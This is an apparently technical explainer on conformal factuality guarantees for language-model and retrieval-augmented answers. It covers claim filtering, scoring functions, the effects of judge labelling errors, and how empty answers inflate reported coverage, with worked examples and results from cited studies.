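Let E(y) be the set of statements that entail an answer y. For the answer "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", this set includes the statement that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The vaguer answer "Lincoln was born in the United States" has a larger set, which also includes the statement that he was born in Ohio. Let y* be the reference, meaning the text or body of knowledge used to judge correctness. An answer y is correct exactly when y* entails it, so correctness is the same event as E(y) covering y*. Deleting a claim makes the answer less specific and enlarges the set, which never has to be written out. The empty answer has the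 largest set because every statement entails it.

The theorem assumes that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and that the filter can, if necessary, remove everything. For any α of at least 1/(n+1),

P(y* entails the filtered answer) ≥ 1−α.

The proof applies the ranking argument to Sₙ₊₁, the highest score of any unsupported claim in the new answer. The filter removes every claim that scores τ or less, so the filtered answer is correct exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ τ. The operator cannot observe Sₙ₊₁, but if no two values are equal, it is at most τ with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and at most 1−α + 1/(n+1).

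The upper bound fails for a system that is already better than its target. If 95% of a system's answers contain no errors and the target is 90%, most values of Sᵢ are minus infinity, and τ usually is too. The filter then keeps everything, and coverage stays at about 95%.

The theorem also requires the merged text to make the same claims as the list it came from. Mohri and Hashimoto assume this, which lets annotators label each claim once instead of judging every possible shortened answer. If the merging model adds a detail, the guarantee no longer covers the text that the user reads. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so that users can compare them.

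### Tied scores

The original version of the method keeps claims that score at least τ, rather than only those above τ. The two rules are equivalent in practice when scores never tie, because the new answer's Sₙ₊₁ has zero probability of equaling τ, but their results can differ a lot when scores do tie.

Suppose that in 30% of answers the highest-scoring unsupported claim scores exactly 0.9, and that no unsupported claim scores higher. With 19 calibration queries and α = 0.10, τ is almost always 0.9. A filter that keeps claims scoring at least 0.9 keeps the unsupported claim in those answers, so it fails 30% of the time instead of 10%. The strict rule, which keeps only claims scoring above τ, removes these claims, along with every supported claim that scores 0.9.

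Mohri and Hashimoto break the ties with random noise, so the threshold falls among the scores near 0.9 and some supported claims remain in the answer. The noise must be added to the claim scores themselves, in the same way for calibration and live queries.

### The first results, with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without retrieval, so their 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest. They took 50 inputs each from FActScore (requests for short biographies), Natural Questions, and MATH (competition problems). They labelled every claim themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowdsourced labels from earlier projects. They counted subjective statements as supported and unverifiable ones as unsupported.

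Filtering raised the share of biographies without errors from less than a third to about 80% and removed about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of correct answers from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. On MATH, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only a tenth of the claims. The filter mostly shortened answers, but it removed every claim from a few biographies. When asked about one Colombian high jumper, for example, the system replied only that it was uncertain of the details.

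The guarantee was checked by splitting each set of 50 cases at random 1,000 times, with 25 for calibration and 25 for testing. Factuality averaged over the splits followed the target closely, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This variation comes from having only 25 cases each for calibration and testing.

### Tolerating a few errors

If one unsupported claim in a list of thirty is acceptable, the operator can keep more of each answer. To allow up to m unsupported claims, the operator changes only the third step, recording the (m+1)-th highest score among the unsupported claims, or minus infinity if there are m or fewer. For example, if m is 1 and an answer's unsupported claims score 0.71, 0.48 and 0.20, the recorded value is 0.48, because any threshold of 0.48 or higher leaves at most one of them. The rest of the procedure and the proof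 are unchanged, and the filtered answer contains at most m unsupported claims with probability at least 1−α.

Allowing a fixed number of errors is lenient towards short answers, since one error could be half of a two-claim answer. Mohri and Hashimoto instead require that at least a chosen fraction of the surviving claims be correct. This makes the calculation slightly harder because a stricter threshold does not always raise the fraction. If three of four surviving claims are correct, removing one of the correct ones lowers the fraction from 75% to 67%. They therefore record the lowest threshold at which the requirement is met and stays met at every stricter threshold. They required 70% for biographies, 90% for Natural Questions and 80% for MATH. The filter then removed fewer claims, but they describe the gains as small. In both versions, the reader does not know which surviving claims are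 wrong.

### Checking claims against retrieved passages

In a RAG system, the score can use the retrieved passages instead of the model's confidence. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, do this with a method called Conformal-RAG. They compute the threshold as before, but score a claim c by

s(c) = max(0, max sim(x, d) · sim(c, d)),

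where the inner maximum is over the retrieved passages d, and sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. A claim scores high if it resembles a passage that in turn resembles the query x.

GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, labels each claim in the calibration set as factual or not, based on the query, the reference answer and the passages. This makes calibration much cheaper, but the guarantee holds only if those labels are right.

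Feng and colleagues tested Conformal-RAG with GPT-4o as the generator on FActScore, HotpotQA, PopQA (questions about Wikipedia subjects) and MedLFQA (medical questions). They compared it with a filter that relied on a language model's own confidence, at targets from 60% to 95%. Both filters met their targets, but on FActScore, with a target of 85%, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of the claims and the confidence-based filter removed 86.8%. Feng and colleagues also calibrated a separate threshold for each kind of medical question, which extends the guarantee to each group.

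The difference on FActScore probably overstates the advantage of the new score. Feng and colleagues observe that at lower targets the filter often had almost nothing to remove, because answers written from retrieved passages already contained few false claims. If close to 85% of answers are already free of errors, even a mediocre score can reach an 85% target while removing few claims. Their comparison does not clearly separate the effect of a better score from that of better answers.

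Filtering by this score also removes true claims that are not close enough to the query. One MedLFQA question asks how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The answer included the claim that no exact waiting time is specified, which was removed because it scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target. A claim that a small amount of alcohol is usually safe with the drug scored 0.472 and stayed. Feng and colleagues present this as a benefit because they consider the first claim factual but irrelevant, though someone who asked "how soon" might find it relevant.

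### Several searches and agents that choose them

When a system searches several times, or acts as an agent that decides whether to search again, the passages behind an answer depend on one another. Like other dependence within a case, this does not invalidate the conformal guarantee if the same pipeline handles calibration and live queries.

The proof only needs the values S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ to be exchangeable with each other. Each comes from one complete run of the system, so it can be written as

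Sᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ*, ωᵢ),

where xᵢ is the query, yᵢ* the reference and ωᵢ the random numbers that the models use when they generate text. The function h covers everything else, including every search, the decision to stop, the writing and splitting of the answer, and the scoring and labelling of the claims. If the triples (xᵢ, yᵢ*, ωᵢ) are exchangeable and h is the same for all of them, the values Sᵢ are exchangeable too.

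The agent that Rehman and Yeh tested shows how much h can contain. Before each decision to search again or stop, the model receives its earlier queries and up to five of the passages found so far. If a follow-up query finds a passage, the claim score uses the passage's similarity to that query, not to the user's question. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a fixed loop rewrites the query, and the score uses the original question throughout. Either rule is valid if it stays fixed.

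The measured coverage agrees with the argument. With 30 calibration cases, the formula predicts that 90.3% of filtered answers will be fully supported at the 90% target and 96.8% at the 95% target. Across two models and three datasets, the fixed loop reached 88.70% to 91.33% at the 90% target and 95.80% to 97.20% at the 95% target. A version with a single search, tested on HotpotQA, reached 89.73% and 96.27%. The agent's coverage, inferred from the figures Rehman and Yeh report, was about 90% to 92% at the lower target and 97% to 98% at the higher one. In all these results, an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported, and many answers were empty at the 95% target.

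The guarantee can still fail if h changes from one query to the next, for example because the agent remembers earlier conversations or searches a website whose contents have changed since calibration. It can also fail if the agent searches again whenever too few claims exceed τ. The threshold then affects which passages and answers the system produces, so live answers no longer come from the process that generated the calibration scores. Rehman and Yeh avoid this by applying the threshold only after the agent has finished searching and written its answer.

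### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting claims one by one can also leave text that does not make sense. This is a problem with defining a correct answer as a set of individually correct claims. The theorem still holds, because it covers the whole answer and allows any statistical dependence between its claims.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about points on a straight line. The model's solution derives two expressions for the slope, sets them equal and solves for an unknown, p, but then makes a mistake in finding a second unknown, q. The ordinary filter removes the mistake but also deletes the second expression for the slope. The next step still begins "Setting these equal", although only one expression remains.

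Coherent factuality is a stricter standard, which a sequence of claims meets if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and an agreed body of background knowledge. To enforce it, a language model draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. A claim's ancestors are the claims that lead to it, directly or through others.

- For any threshold, the filter first removes the claims that do not score above it, and then every claim that has lost an ancestor.
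- For each calibration query, the operator records the highest threshold at which the remaining claims are not coherently factual, or minus infinity if there is none.

The rest of the method is ordinary split conformal prediction. The lower bound on coverage holds even if the graphs are wrong, as long as people judge the calibration answers correctly, because a bad graph only makes the rule for choosing claims worse. Running the ordinary filter first and then deleting the orphaned claims is simpler, but it usually overshoots the target and removes more than necessary.

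Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested this on the MATH problems and GPT-4 answers from the original experiments, using GPT-4o to draw the graphs. Their filter made 90% of answers coherently factual and kept close to 80% of the claims. The ordinary filter missed its targets under the stricter definition. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also asked the model to complete the filtered solutions. With α = 0.05, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% when it started from coherent fragments, but only to 26% when it started from fragments left by the ordinary filter.

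The method suits reasoning better than lists of facts. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, since a person's birthplace does not follow from their profession. Many RAG answers are more like biographies than proofs, and the ordinary filter may be adequate for them if each claim can be understood by itself. Dependence between claims matters more for multi-step questions, where the last claim often follows from two earlier ones. A coherent answer can still be incomplete, so the boiler answer that leaves out when to close the valve could pass this test.

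### Learning a score for connected claims

Coherent filtering can discard many true claims because it removes each low-scoring claim along with everything that relies on it. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) find that coherent filtering with hand-made scores removes up to 60% of true claims when α is below 0.10. They train a score so that filtering keeps as many true claims as possible.

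Ordinary training methods cannot do this directly, because a claim is either kept or removed, and a small change in its score usually has no effect. Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore use a smooth version of the filter during training. In place of a yes-or-no decision, each claim has a probability of staying,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(c) − τ)/T)),

which approaches the original rule as T shrinks towards zero. A weighted geometric mean then combines the claim's probability with those of its ancestors, so the result is close to zero if any ancestor is likely to go. Similar approximations replace the calculation of the threshold. After training, they return to the exact filter and use only the learned score, which preserves the guarantee as long as the calibration data played no part in the training.

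One MATH example shows why this helps. GPT-5 mini solved a problem correctly in 12 steps with Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model rarely chose this approach when it solved the problem again, so a score based on repetition rated key steps at zero and the filter deleted all 12. With the learned score, which also used each step's position and its links to other steps, the filter kept nine.

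On 202 MATH problems, the learned score met the coverage target for α between 0.05 and 0.08 and kept 60% to 105% more claims than the hand-made score. The largest gain was 141%, at α = 0.03, where coverage fell short of the target by up to half a percentage point. Even there, the filter kept an average of only 1.76 claims per problem out of 7.3, compared with 0.73 with the hand-made score. At α = 0.02 and below, it removed every claim. Results were less consistent on FELM, a benchmark with shorter chains of reasoning, where the hand-made score sometimes kept more claims.

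### Choosing a whole answer instead

A filter can only delete claims, even if the model would have written a better answer on a second attempt. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, leave the text intact and calibrate which answers the system may return. For each query, they sample M answers and score each one by multiplying its claim scores. Each claim score estimates the probability that the claim is correct, given that the earlier ones are. The system picks at random among the answers that score at least τ, or abstains if there are none.

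Abstention has a fixed weight β before the threshold applies, and the M answers share the remaining 1−β equally. If a share a of the samples passes the threshold, and a share w passes but contains an error, the probability of returning a wrong answer is

(1−β)w / (β + (1−β)a).

With M = 20 and β = 0.1, suppose eight answers pass and two of them are wrong. Then a = 0.4 and w = 0.1, so the system returns a wrong answer with probability 0.09/0.46, or about 20%, and abstains with probability 0.10/0.46, or about 22%. If no answer passes, it always abstains.

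Calibration has to average this error probability over the n calibration queries. A stricter threshold can briefly make it worse, by removing a correct answer before a wrong one, so Emmenegger and colleagues use the highest error probability at τ or any stricter threshold, written H̄ᵢ(τ) for query i. They then choose the lowest τ for which

(H̄₁(τ) + … + H̄ₙ(τ) + 1) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 counts the new query as a certain failure, which makes the rule conservative. The overall probability of a wrong answer is then at most α, counting abstentions as correct. The guarantee holds exactly when the live system also draws M answers and chooses among them in this way. With other sampling methods, it holds only in the limit as M grows.

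Emmenegger and colleagues compared the method with claim filtering on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems, using Llama 3.3 70B and 20 answers per query. Both methods met their targets. On MATH, claim filtering left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. When the system returned whole answers instead, the solutions it returned were more often complete as the target rose.

On biographies, a language model acting as judge preferred the whole answers when it compared only answers with content, but it preferred filtering overall because it rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. The whole biographies returned were also slightly more likely to contain an error. If a model knows little about a person, all 20 biographies may contain errors, so choosing among them cannot help. The comparison may also have put the filter at a slight disadvantage, because in these tests it removed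 whole sentences instead of separately extracted claims.

None of these experiments on coherence, learned scores or whole answers used retrieval. In a RAG system, whole-answer selection would require generating and checking 20 answers per query, so it makes most sense when a partial answer is of little use.

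## Scoring claims and labelling the calibration data

The claim filter needs a score and a label for every claim in the calibration set. The system also computes the score for claims in live answers, while the label marks a calibration claim as supported or unsupported. A poor score makes the filter delete too much, but wrong labels can make the guarantee false.

### Valid scores and useful scores

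The ranking argument works for any score that the operator fixes before calibration. Mohri and Hashimoto tested two deliberately crude scores, a random number and the claim's position in the answer, and both have the same guarantee as a score from GPT-4.

Suppose every answer has eight supported and two unsupported claims, and each claim gets a random score between 0 and 1. Both unsupported claims score below a threshold t with probability t², so a 90% target needs a threshold of about 0.95. The filter then deletes 95% of all claims and leaves, on average, half a claim per answer. A perfect score would give every supported claim a 1 and every unsupported claim a 0, so the filter would delete only the unsupported ones.

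Real scores lie in between. In an invented example, the boiler assistant makes ten claims about how to bleed a radiator. The operator has calibrated two scores on the same queries with α = 0.10. Score A comes from an entailment model and has a threshold of 0.62. Score B is the generator's stated confidence and has a threshold of 0.90.

| Claim | Supported | Score A | Kept by A | Score B | Kept by B |
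|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the heating off first | Yes | 0.97 | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |
| Start on the lowest floor | Yes | 0.91 | Yes | 0.90 | No |
| The bleed valve is at the top | Yes | 0.94 | Yes | 0.98 | Yes |
| Turn the key anticlockwise | Yes | 0.88 | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |
| Half a turn is enough | Yes | 0.79 | Yes | 0.85 | No |
| Close the valve when water appears | Yes | 0.93 | Yes | 0.90 | No |
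| Bleeding lowers the boiler pressure | Yes | 0.84 | Yes | 0.80 | No |
| Refill to 1.5 bar | Yes | 0.71 | Yes | 0.70 | No |
| Radiators need bleeding every month | No | 0.55 | No | 0.85 | No |
| Bleeding them yourself voids the warranty | No | 0.31 | No | 0.60 | No |

Both filters remove the two unsupported claims, and both meet the 90% target over many queries. But A keeps all eight supported claims, while B keeps only three. In the calibration answers, the generator often assigned high confidence to unsupported claims, which raised B's threshold to 0.90.

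In *Calibration Is Not Verification*, Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026) measured such a gap on answers that merge the output of several models. At the 90% target, a score based on agreement between the models kept 3.1% of the supported claims in biographies, while the best score based on a single model kept 0.9%. On medical questions, the agreement score kept 37.3% and the single-model scores kept 25.9% to 28.2%. Calibration only picks a cut-off on a given ranking of claims, so it cannot fix a ranking that puts false claims near the top.

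### Similarity between claim, passage and query

A slightly more general form of the Conformal-RAG score, by Feng and colleagues, also covers systems that search several times:

s(c) = max(0, max r(d) · sim(c, d)).

Here r(d) is the similarity between passage d and the query that retrieved it. When there is only one search, that query is the user's question. A passage with a similarity of 0.8 to the query and 0.9 to the claim gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Another passage matches the claim better, at 0.95, but its similarity to the query is only 0.5, so it gives 0.475. The claim's score is the larger of the two products, 0.72.

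This score takes little compute, but it measures shared subject matter rather than support. "Close the valve at 1.5 bar" and "close the valve at 2.5 bar" have very similar embeddings, so both score highly against a manual that contains the first statement. Rehman and Yeh's results with GPT-6 Luna show that this weakness matters more for some questions than for others. On Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of claims kept from 63% to 11% but raised the supported share of those claims only from 86.8% to 90.2%, so about one in ten of even the highest-scoring claims was unsupported. On HotpotQA, the supported share rose from 88.6% to 97.1%.

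When an agent writes its own follow-up queries, r(d) no longer measures relevance to the user's question. Suppose the agent finds the Ottoman vizier's name in its first search and then searches for his birthplace. A passage about the birthplace might have a similarity of 0.35 to the original question and 0.80 to the follow-up. A claim with a similarity of 0.9 to this passage would then score 0.32 using the original question and 0.72 using the follow-up. Using the follow-up therefore helps the filter keep the later steps of a multi-step answer.

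It also removes a safeguard. If the agent pursues the wrong vizier, its query closely matches passages about the wrong man, and claims about him score highly. The order of the searches also affects the scores, because a passage that two queries find keeps its similarity to the earlier query. Rehman and Yeh did not compare the two rules, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

### Entailment by a document or its sentences

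NLI models, which Jenkins and Cardei used to sort passages, estimate whether a text entails a claim, so they can tell 1.5 bar from 2.5 bar. The simplest scoring method gives the model the whole reference text with the claim and uses the probability of entailment as the score.

Other versions compare the claim with one sentence at a time and then combine the results. Chen, Chen and colleagues test two ways of doing this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* Their "conservative" score treats a claim as entailed only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. Their "average" score is the mean over all sentences that the model does not class as neutral. Rahali and colleagues instead use the single best sentence,

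e(c) = max over sentences ℓ of max(0, p_ent(ℓ, c) − p_con(ℓ, c)),

where p_ent and p_con are the probabilities that sentence ℓ entails or contradicts the claim.

Any sentence-level score can miss the support for a claim that combines facts from two sentences. The conservative rule is also fragile on long documents. If the NLI model wrongly predicts a contradiction for 1% of sentences, and these errors are independent, the rule will reject a supported claim 63% of the time on a page of 100 sentences.

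### Stated confidence and repeated answers

An operator can also ask a language model how likely a claim is to be correct. Without the passages, the model relies only on its training. With the passages in the prompt, it works like a slower but more flexible entailment model, and can give high scores to claims that follow from the text by calculation or deduction. The wording of the prompt determines what the score measures. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to rate how well the reference supports the claim. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) has several models estimate the probability that the claim is true, using their general knowledge as well, so a familiar fact that no passage mentions can still score highly.

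Agreement scores look at behaviour instead. For their frequency score, Mohri and Hashimoto sample five more answers to the same question and count how many of them contain the claim. The count can take only six values, so they break ties with GPT-4's stated confidence. Rahali and colleagues use M different models instead of repeated samples and average their support,

A(c) = (e₁(c) + … + e_M(c)) / M,

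where eₘ(c) is the best-sentence entailment score of the claim against model m's answer.

Scoring claims by agreement between models can give a high score to a false claim that several models generate, or a low score to an obscure true claim that only one generates. Retrieval can make the first problem worse, since answers written from the same misleading passage will probably contain the same error.

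Rahali and colleagues tried to catch shared errors by having a model compare each claim with plausible alternatives, such as a neighbouring date, without looking anything up. On a balanced sample of biography claims, this method ranked a supported claim above an unsupported one 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement alone did so 68.7% of the time, and combining the signals by taking the most pessimistic one lowered that to 65.2%. A model that doesn't know a date can't distinguish it from nearby dates, so including its guesses makes a better score less accurate.

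### Combining evidence and memory

A more successful combination comes from Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They call a claim faithful if the retrieved passages entail it. Their method, FRANQ, scores a claim by

s(c) = p · u₁(c) + (1 − p) · u₂(c),

where p is the estimated probability that the claim is faithful, u₁ estimates whether it is true if it is faithful, and u₂ whether it is true if it is not.

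For long answers, p comes from AlignScore, a small model trained to check a claim against a text. The other two numbers are based on the probability the generator assigned to the words of the claim, with the passages in the prompt for u₁ and without them for u₂. A claim with p = 0.3, u₁ = 0.9 and u₂ = 0.6 scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. Raw word probabilities are poor estimates of truth, so FRANQ first adjusts u₁ on labelled faithful claims and u₂ on labelled unfaithful ones. These labels must come from data outside the conformal calibration set. On long answers, the benefit levelled off after about 300 labelled claims.

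Fadeeva and colleagues tested the score on long answers to 76 difficult questions and on short answers from four benchmarks. For long answers by Llama 3B, it reached 0.140 on a measure of how well a score picks out false claims, compared with 0.075 for AlignScore alone and 0.064 for memory alone. These values are low partly because few claims were false. A version of FRANQ came first for every model, but the best version varied, and on short answers its lead over ordinary uncertainty scores was often small.

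The combination is most useful when the passages are wrong. A score based only on the passages cannot detect errors in them. When Fadeeva and colleagues planted plausible errors in half of the retrieved passages, AlignScore scored 0.659 on the same measure, memory alone 0.801 and FRANQ 0.813. For this test, FRANQ also used memory to judge the faithful claims. FRANQ has no guarantee of its own, but a conformal filter could use it like any other fixed score.

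### Comparing scores under the same filter

Chen and colleagues ran stated-confidence and entailment scores through the same conformal filter. They used biographies of 601 people from FActScore, 1,050 problems from MATH and 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. They assumed a perfect retriever, so the generator always received text that contained or implied the answer. This text was the person's Wikipedia page for biographies, the benchmark's long answer for Natural Questions, and a GPT-5 nano summary of the necessary theory for MATH.

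The study used 13 open language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. GPT-5 nano wrote the answers in several of the experiments, and it also split answers into claims, labelled the claims and merged those left after filtering.

Several choices affected how many true claims a stated-confidence score kept:

- Showing the reference to the scoring model helped on all three datasets.
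- A number between 0 and 1 worked better than a yes or no, which makes sense because yes-or-no scores nearly always tie.
- Averaging five ratings helped, but asking the model to reason step by step or to quote its evidence gave no reliable gain.
- Larger models were not reliably better. Results improved with size for Llama, got worse for Qwen3 and showed no pattern for SmolLM2.

On biographies, entailment models scored claims as well as or better than language models' stated confidence, using a fraction of the compute. The document-level score, from a model with only 184 million parameters, matched or beat the stated confidence of every language model in the comparison. On MATH, however, filtering by stated confidence kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. The reference text for MATH contained general theory, from which the steps of a solution have to be derived.

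Chen and colleagues report that the entailment model uses more than 100 times less computation than the language models. Their own estimates for processing 2,000 tokens are 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for the entailment model, 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b and 3.28 × 10¹³ for Qwen3-8B, so the language models need 29 and 67 times as many. The reported figure of more than 100 would fit if it includes the five ratings per claim, which raise the ratios to about 147 and 335.

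The set-up probably favoured entailment. The reference was always complete, and GPT-5 nano labelled each biography claim against the same text that the entailment model read. A real retriever can miss the passage that supports a true claim, and the claim then scores poorly. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, an earlier paper from a 2025 machine learning workshop, ranks the scoring methods differently. In its tests, the confidence a model stated when given the reference generally kept more true claims than the other scores did, while entailment let through the fewest false claims when the answers contained planted hallucinations. A small entailment model is a sensible first choice for answers that restate documents, but it is not clearly the best in every setting.

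### Supported and true

The guarantee applies to whatever property the labels record. Mohri and Hashimoto note that it holds for any definition of entailment, whether the judge is a domain expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker. In many RAG studies, the label records whether a reference text supports the claim. For biographies, for example, Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-5 nano to mark a claim as false if the text contradicts it or does not support it well, or if the case is ambiguous.

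A claim can be supported by the reference but false, for example if it repeats a misprint in the boiler manual. It can also be true but unsupported, like the claim that radiators get hot if the manual never mentions it. When the labels record support, a 90% guarantee means that at least 90% of answers contain only claims that the reference supports, so those answers can still repeat errors in the reference.

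Support may be the right standard for an assistant that must follow company policy, but an operator who wants true answers needs labels based on wider evidence. Fadeeva and colleagues labelled their long answers for both support and truth, using a version of GPT-4o with web search. The choice also affects how much the filter removes. If the labels record support, a true claim from the model's memory counts as an error, and when such claims score highly, they raise the threshold for every answer.

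### What a lenient judge does to coverage

Labels can also be wrong by their own standard. Let J be the event that the judge would mark every claim in the filtered answer as supported, and T the event that every one of those claims really is supported. Calibration on the judge's labels ensures that P(J) ≥ 1−α. Let ε be an upper limit on the probability that the filtered answer contains an unsupported claim and the judge passes it anyway. Then

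P(T) ≥ P(J) − P(J and not T) ≥ 1 − α − ε.

With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.04, true coverage is at least 86%. Out of 1,000 answers, we expect the judge to reject at most 100 and wrongly accept at most 40. Setting α to 0.06 restores the 90% guarantee.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will change. If the measured prediction errors are smaller than the true ones with probability at most β, the total failure probability is at most α + β. The bound requires this limit on underestimation, and measurements that are only right on average are not enough. A judge of claims needs a similar limit, because wrongly rejecting a good answer does not make up for wrongly passing a bad one.

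The operator may have an estimate of m, the share of bad filtered answers that the judge misses. The bad answers that the judge catches make up at most α of all answers, so the share of bad answers is at most α/(1−m). For example, if the judge catches 19 of every 28 bad answers, a 90% target guarantees only 1 − 0.10 × 28/19, or 85.3%. An estimate of m from unfiltered answers may be too low, because the unsupported claims that survive the filter are the ones that look best supported.

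### Random errors and biased ones

Random labelling errors usually make the filter stricter. Each calibration answer contributes the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, and most high-scoring claims are supported. If an answer has ten supported claims with high scores and the judge mislabels 5% of claims at random, the judge has a 40% chance of marking at least one of them as unsupported. That answer then contributes a score that is too high, which raises the threshold.

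*IntroConformal* (2026) reports this effect for a filter on claims about images. With up to 15% of the calibration labels flipped at random, the error rate on correctly labelled test data stayed within its limit, but abstention rose from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for a system in which a language model picks the better of two answers or abstains. The error rate stayed below the 10% limit with up to 20% of labels flipped, though at 20% the system often decided almost no cases.

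These results have little bearing on a judge whose errors are systematic. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that noisy labels typically make conformal sets too cautious, and that users can safely calibrate with such labels except in some adversarial cases. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves that coverage can rise or fall, depending on how the label errors relate to the scores. A judge that accepts false claims because they are fluent and closely resemble a passage can lower coverage, because many scores also rate those claims too highly.

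### How well model judges agree with people

Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 biography claims. GPT-5 nano's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the students' labels matched each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as support for using the model as a judge. The result suggests that the model is about as consistent as one student, but the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, so the standard itself is unclear. Agreement rates also do not separate lenient errors, which threaten coverage, from strict ones, which only cause good claims to be discarded.

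Two other checks give some idea of the direction of the labelling errors. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 40 claims. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.898, and most errors were correct claims marked as wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues found that their judge was right about 90% of the time when it called a claim true, but only about 40% of the time when it called one false or unverifiable. They therefore had people review the claims it called false or unverifiable, which raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91% on Llama 3B's answers.

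That review makes sense for building a dataset, but a conformal guarantee requires at least as much attention to the claims marked true, because the lenient errors are among them. Small error rates per claim also add up. If 10% of the claims that the judge calls true are false, an answer that keeps five claims judged true has a 41% chance of containing at least one false claim, assuming the errors are independent. Even at 2% per claim, the chance is almost 10%.

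### One model in several roles

In much of this research, the same model does several jobs. GPT-4o writes, splits, labels and merges the answers in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, each model also decides what to search for and then checks its own claims. The guarantee holds even when the generator scores its own claims, because it holds however bad the scores are. But labels from the generator can undermine it. If a model misreads a passage when it writes a claim, it may well misread it again when it judges the claim. The claim is then wrongly labelled "supported", and the threshold comes out too low.

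The test results will not show the problem, because the same judge also labels the test answers. Reported coverage of 90% means only that the model labels 90% of its own filtered answers as correct. Feng and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the judge a reference answer that was not given to the generator. Using a judge from another model family may also help, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

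The operator can address the problem directly by having people look for unsupported claims in a sample of answers that the judge has passed in full. If they find none in 100 answers, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of passed answers contain any. This puts ε at no more than 0.03, so an α of 0.07 would be enough for a true 90% target.

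## Empty answers and withheld answers

A filter can reach a 95% target by removing nearly everything, even when every calibration label is right. An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success under the conformal guarantee. This convention is necessary because some answers consist entirely of false claims, and the filter must be able to remove them all. But it also means that the non-empty answers users receive can be much less reliable than the target suggests.

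### How empty answers raise coverage

Let N be the event that at least one claim survives filtering, and S the event that every surviving claim is supported. An empty answer always satisfies S, so

P(S) = P(not N) + P(N) × P(S | N).

Rehman and Yeh report both parts of this sum for their search agent. With GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions and a 95% target, only 17.23% of answers were non-empty, and 89.14% of these were fully supported. Coverage was therefore about

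0.8277 + 0.1723 × 0.8914 = 0.981.

With the filter, about 154 out of 1,000 users would get a fully supported answer, 19 would get an answer with at least one unsupported claim, and the rest would get nothing. Without it, all 1,000 would get an answer, and about 653 of those answers would be fully supported.

The guarantee also limits the error rate among non-empty answers, but only loosely. An answer can fail only if it is non-empty, so

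P(not S | N) = P(not S) / P(N) ≤ α / P(N).

Here the bound is 0.05/0.1723, or about 29%, so a valid 95% guarantee allows unsupported claims in almost three of every ten answers that users see. The measured rate was lower, at about 11%. An operator can calculate the bound without new labels, using the system's logs of how often it answers.

The 11% may be too low, though. Rehman and Yeh calculated the supported share in each of their 100 splits and averaged the results, so a split with one surviving answer counts as much as a split with ten, and a split with none does not count. With 30 calibration cases, the ranking argument gives a coverage of 96.8% rather than 98.1%. Combined with a non-empty rate of 17.23%, that implies an error rate of about 19% among non-empty answers.

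### What survives after several searches

The agent study and its companion on a fixed search loop, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, average over 100 splits of the same 60 answers for each model and dataset. This reduces the random variation from how the answers are split, but not from retrieval, generation or the choice of questions.

| System and model | Dataset | Non-empty at 90% target | Non-empty at 95% target | Claims kept at 95% target | Non-empty answers fully supported at 95% target |
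|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 79.6% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| | Natural Questions | 51.4% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| | TriviaQA | 74.4% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |
| Agent, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 77.6% | 38.7% | 27.1% | 93.3% |
| | Natural Questions | 51.2% | 21.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% |
| | TriviaQA | 73.5% | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% |
| Fixed loop, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 60.6% | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
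| | Natural Questions | 66.5% | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
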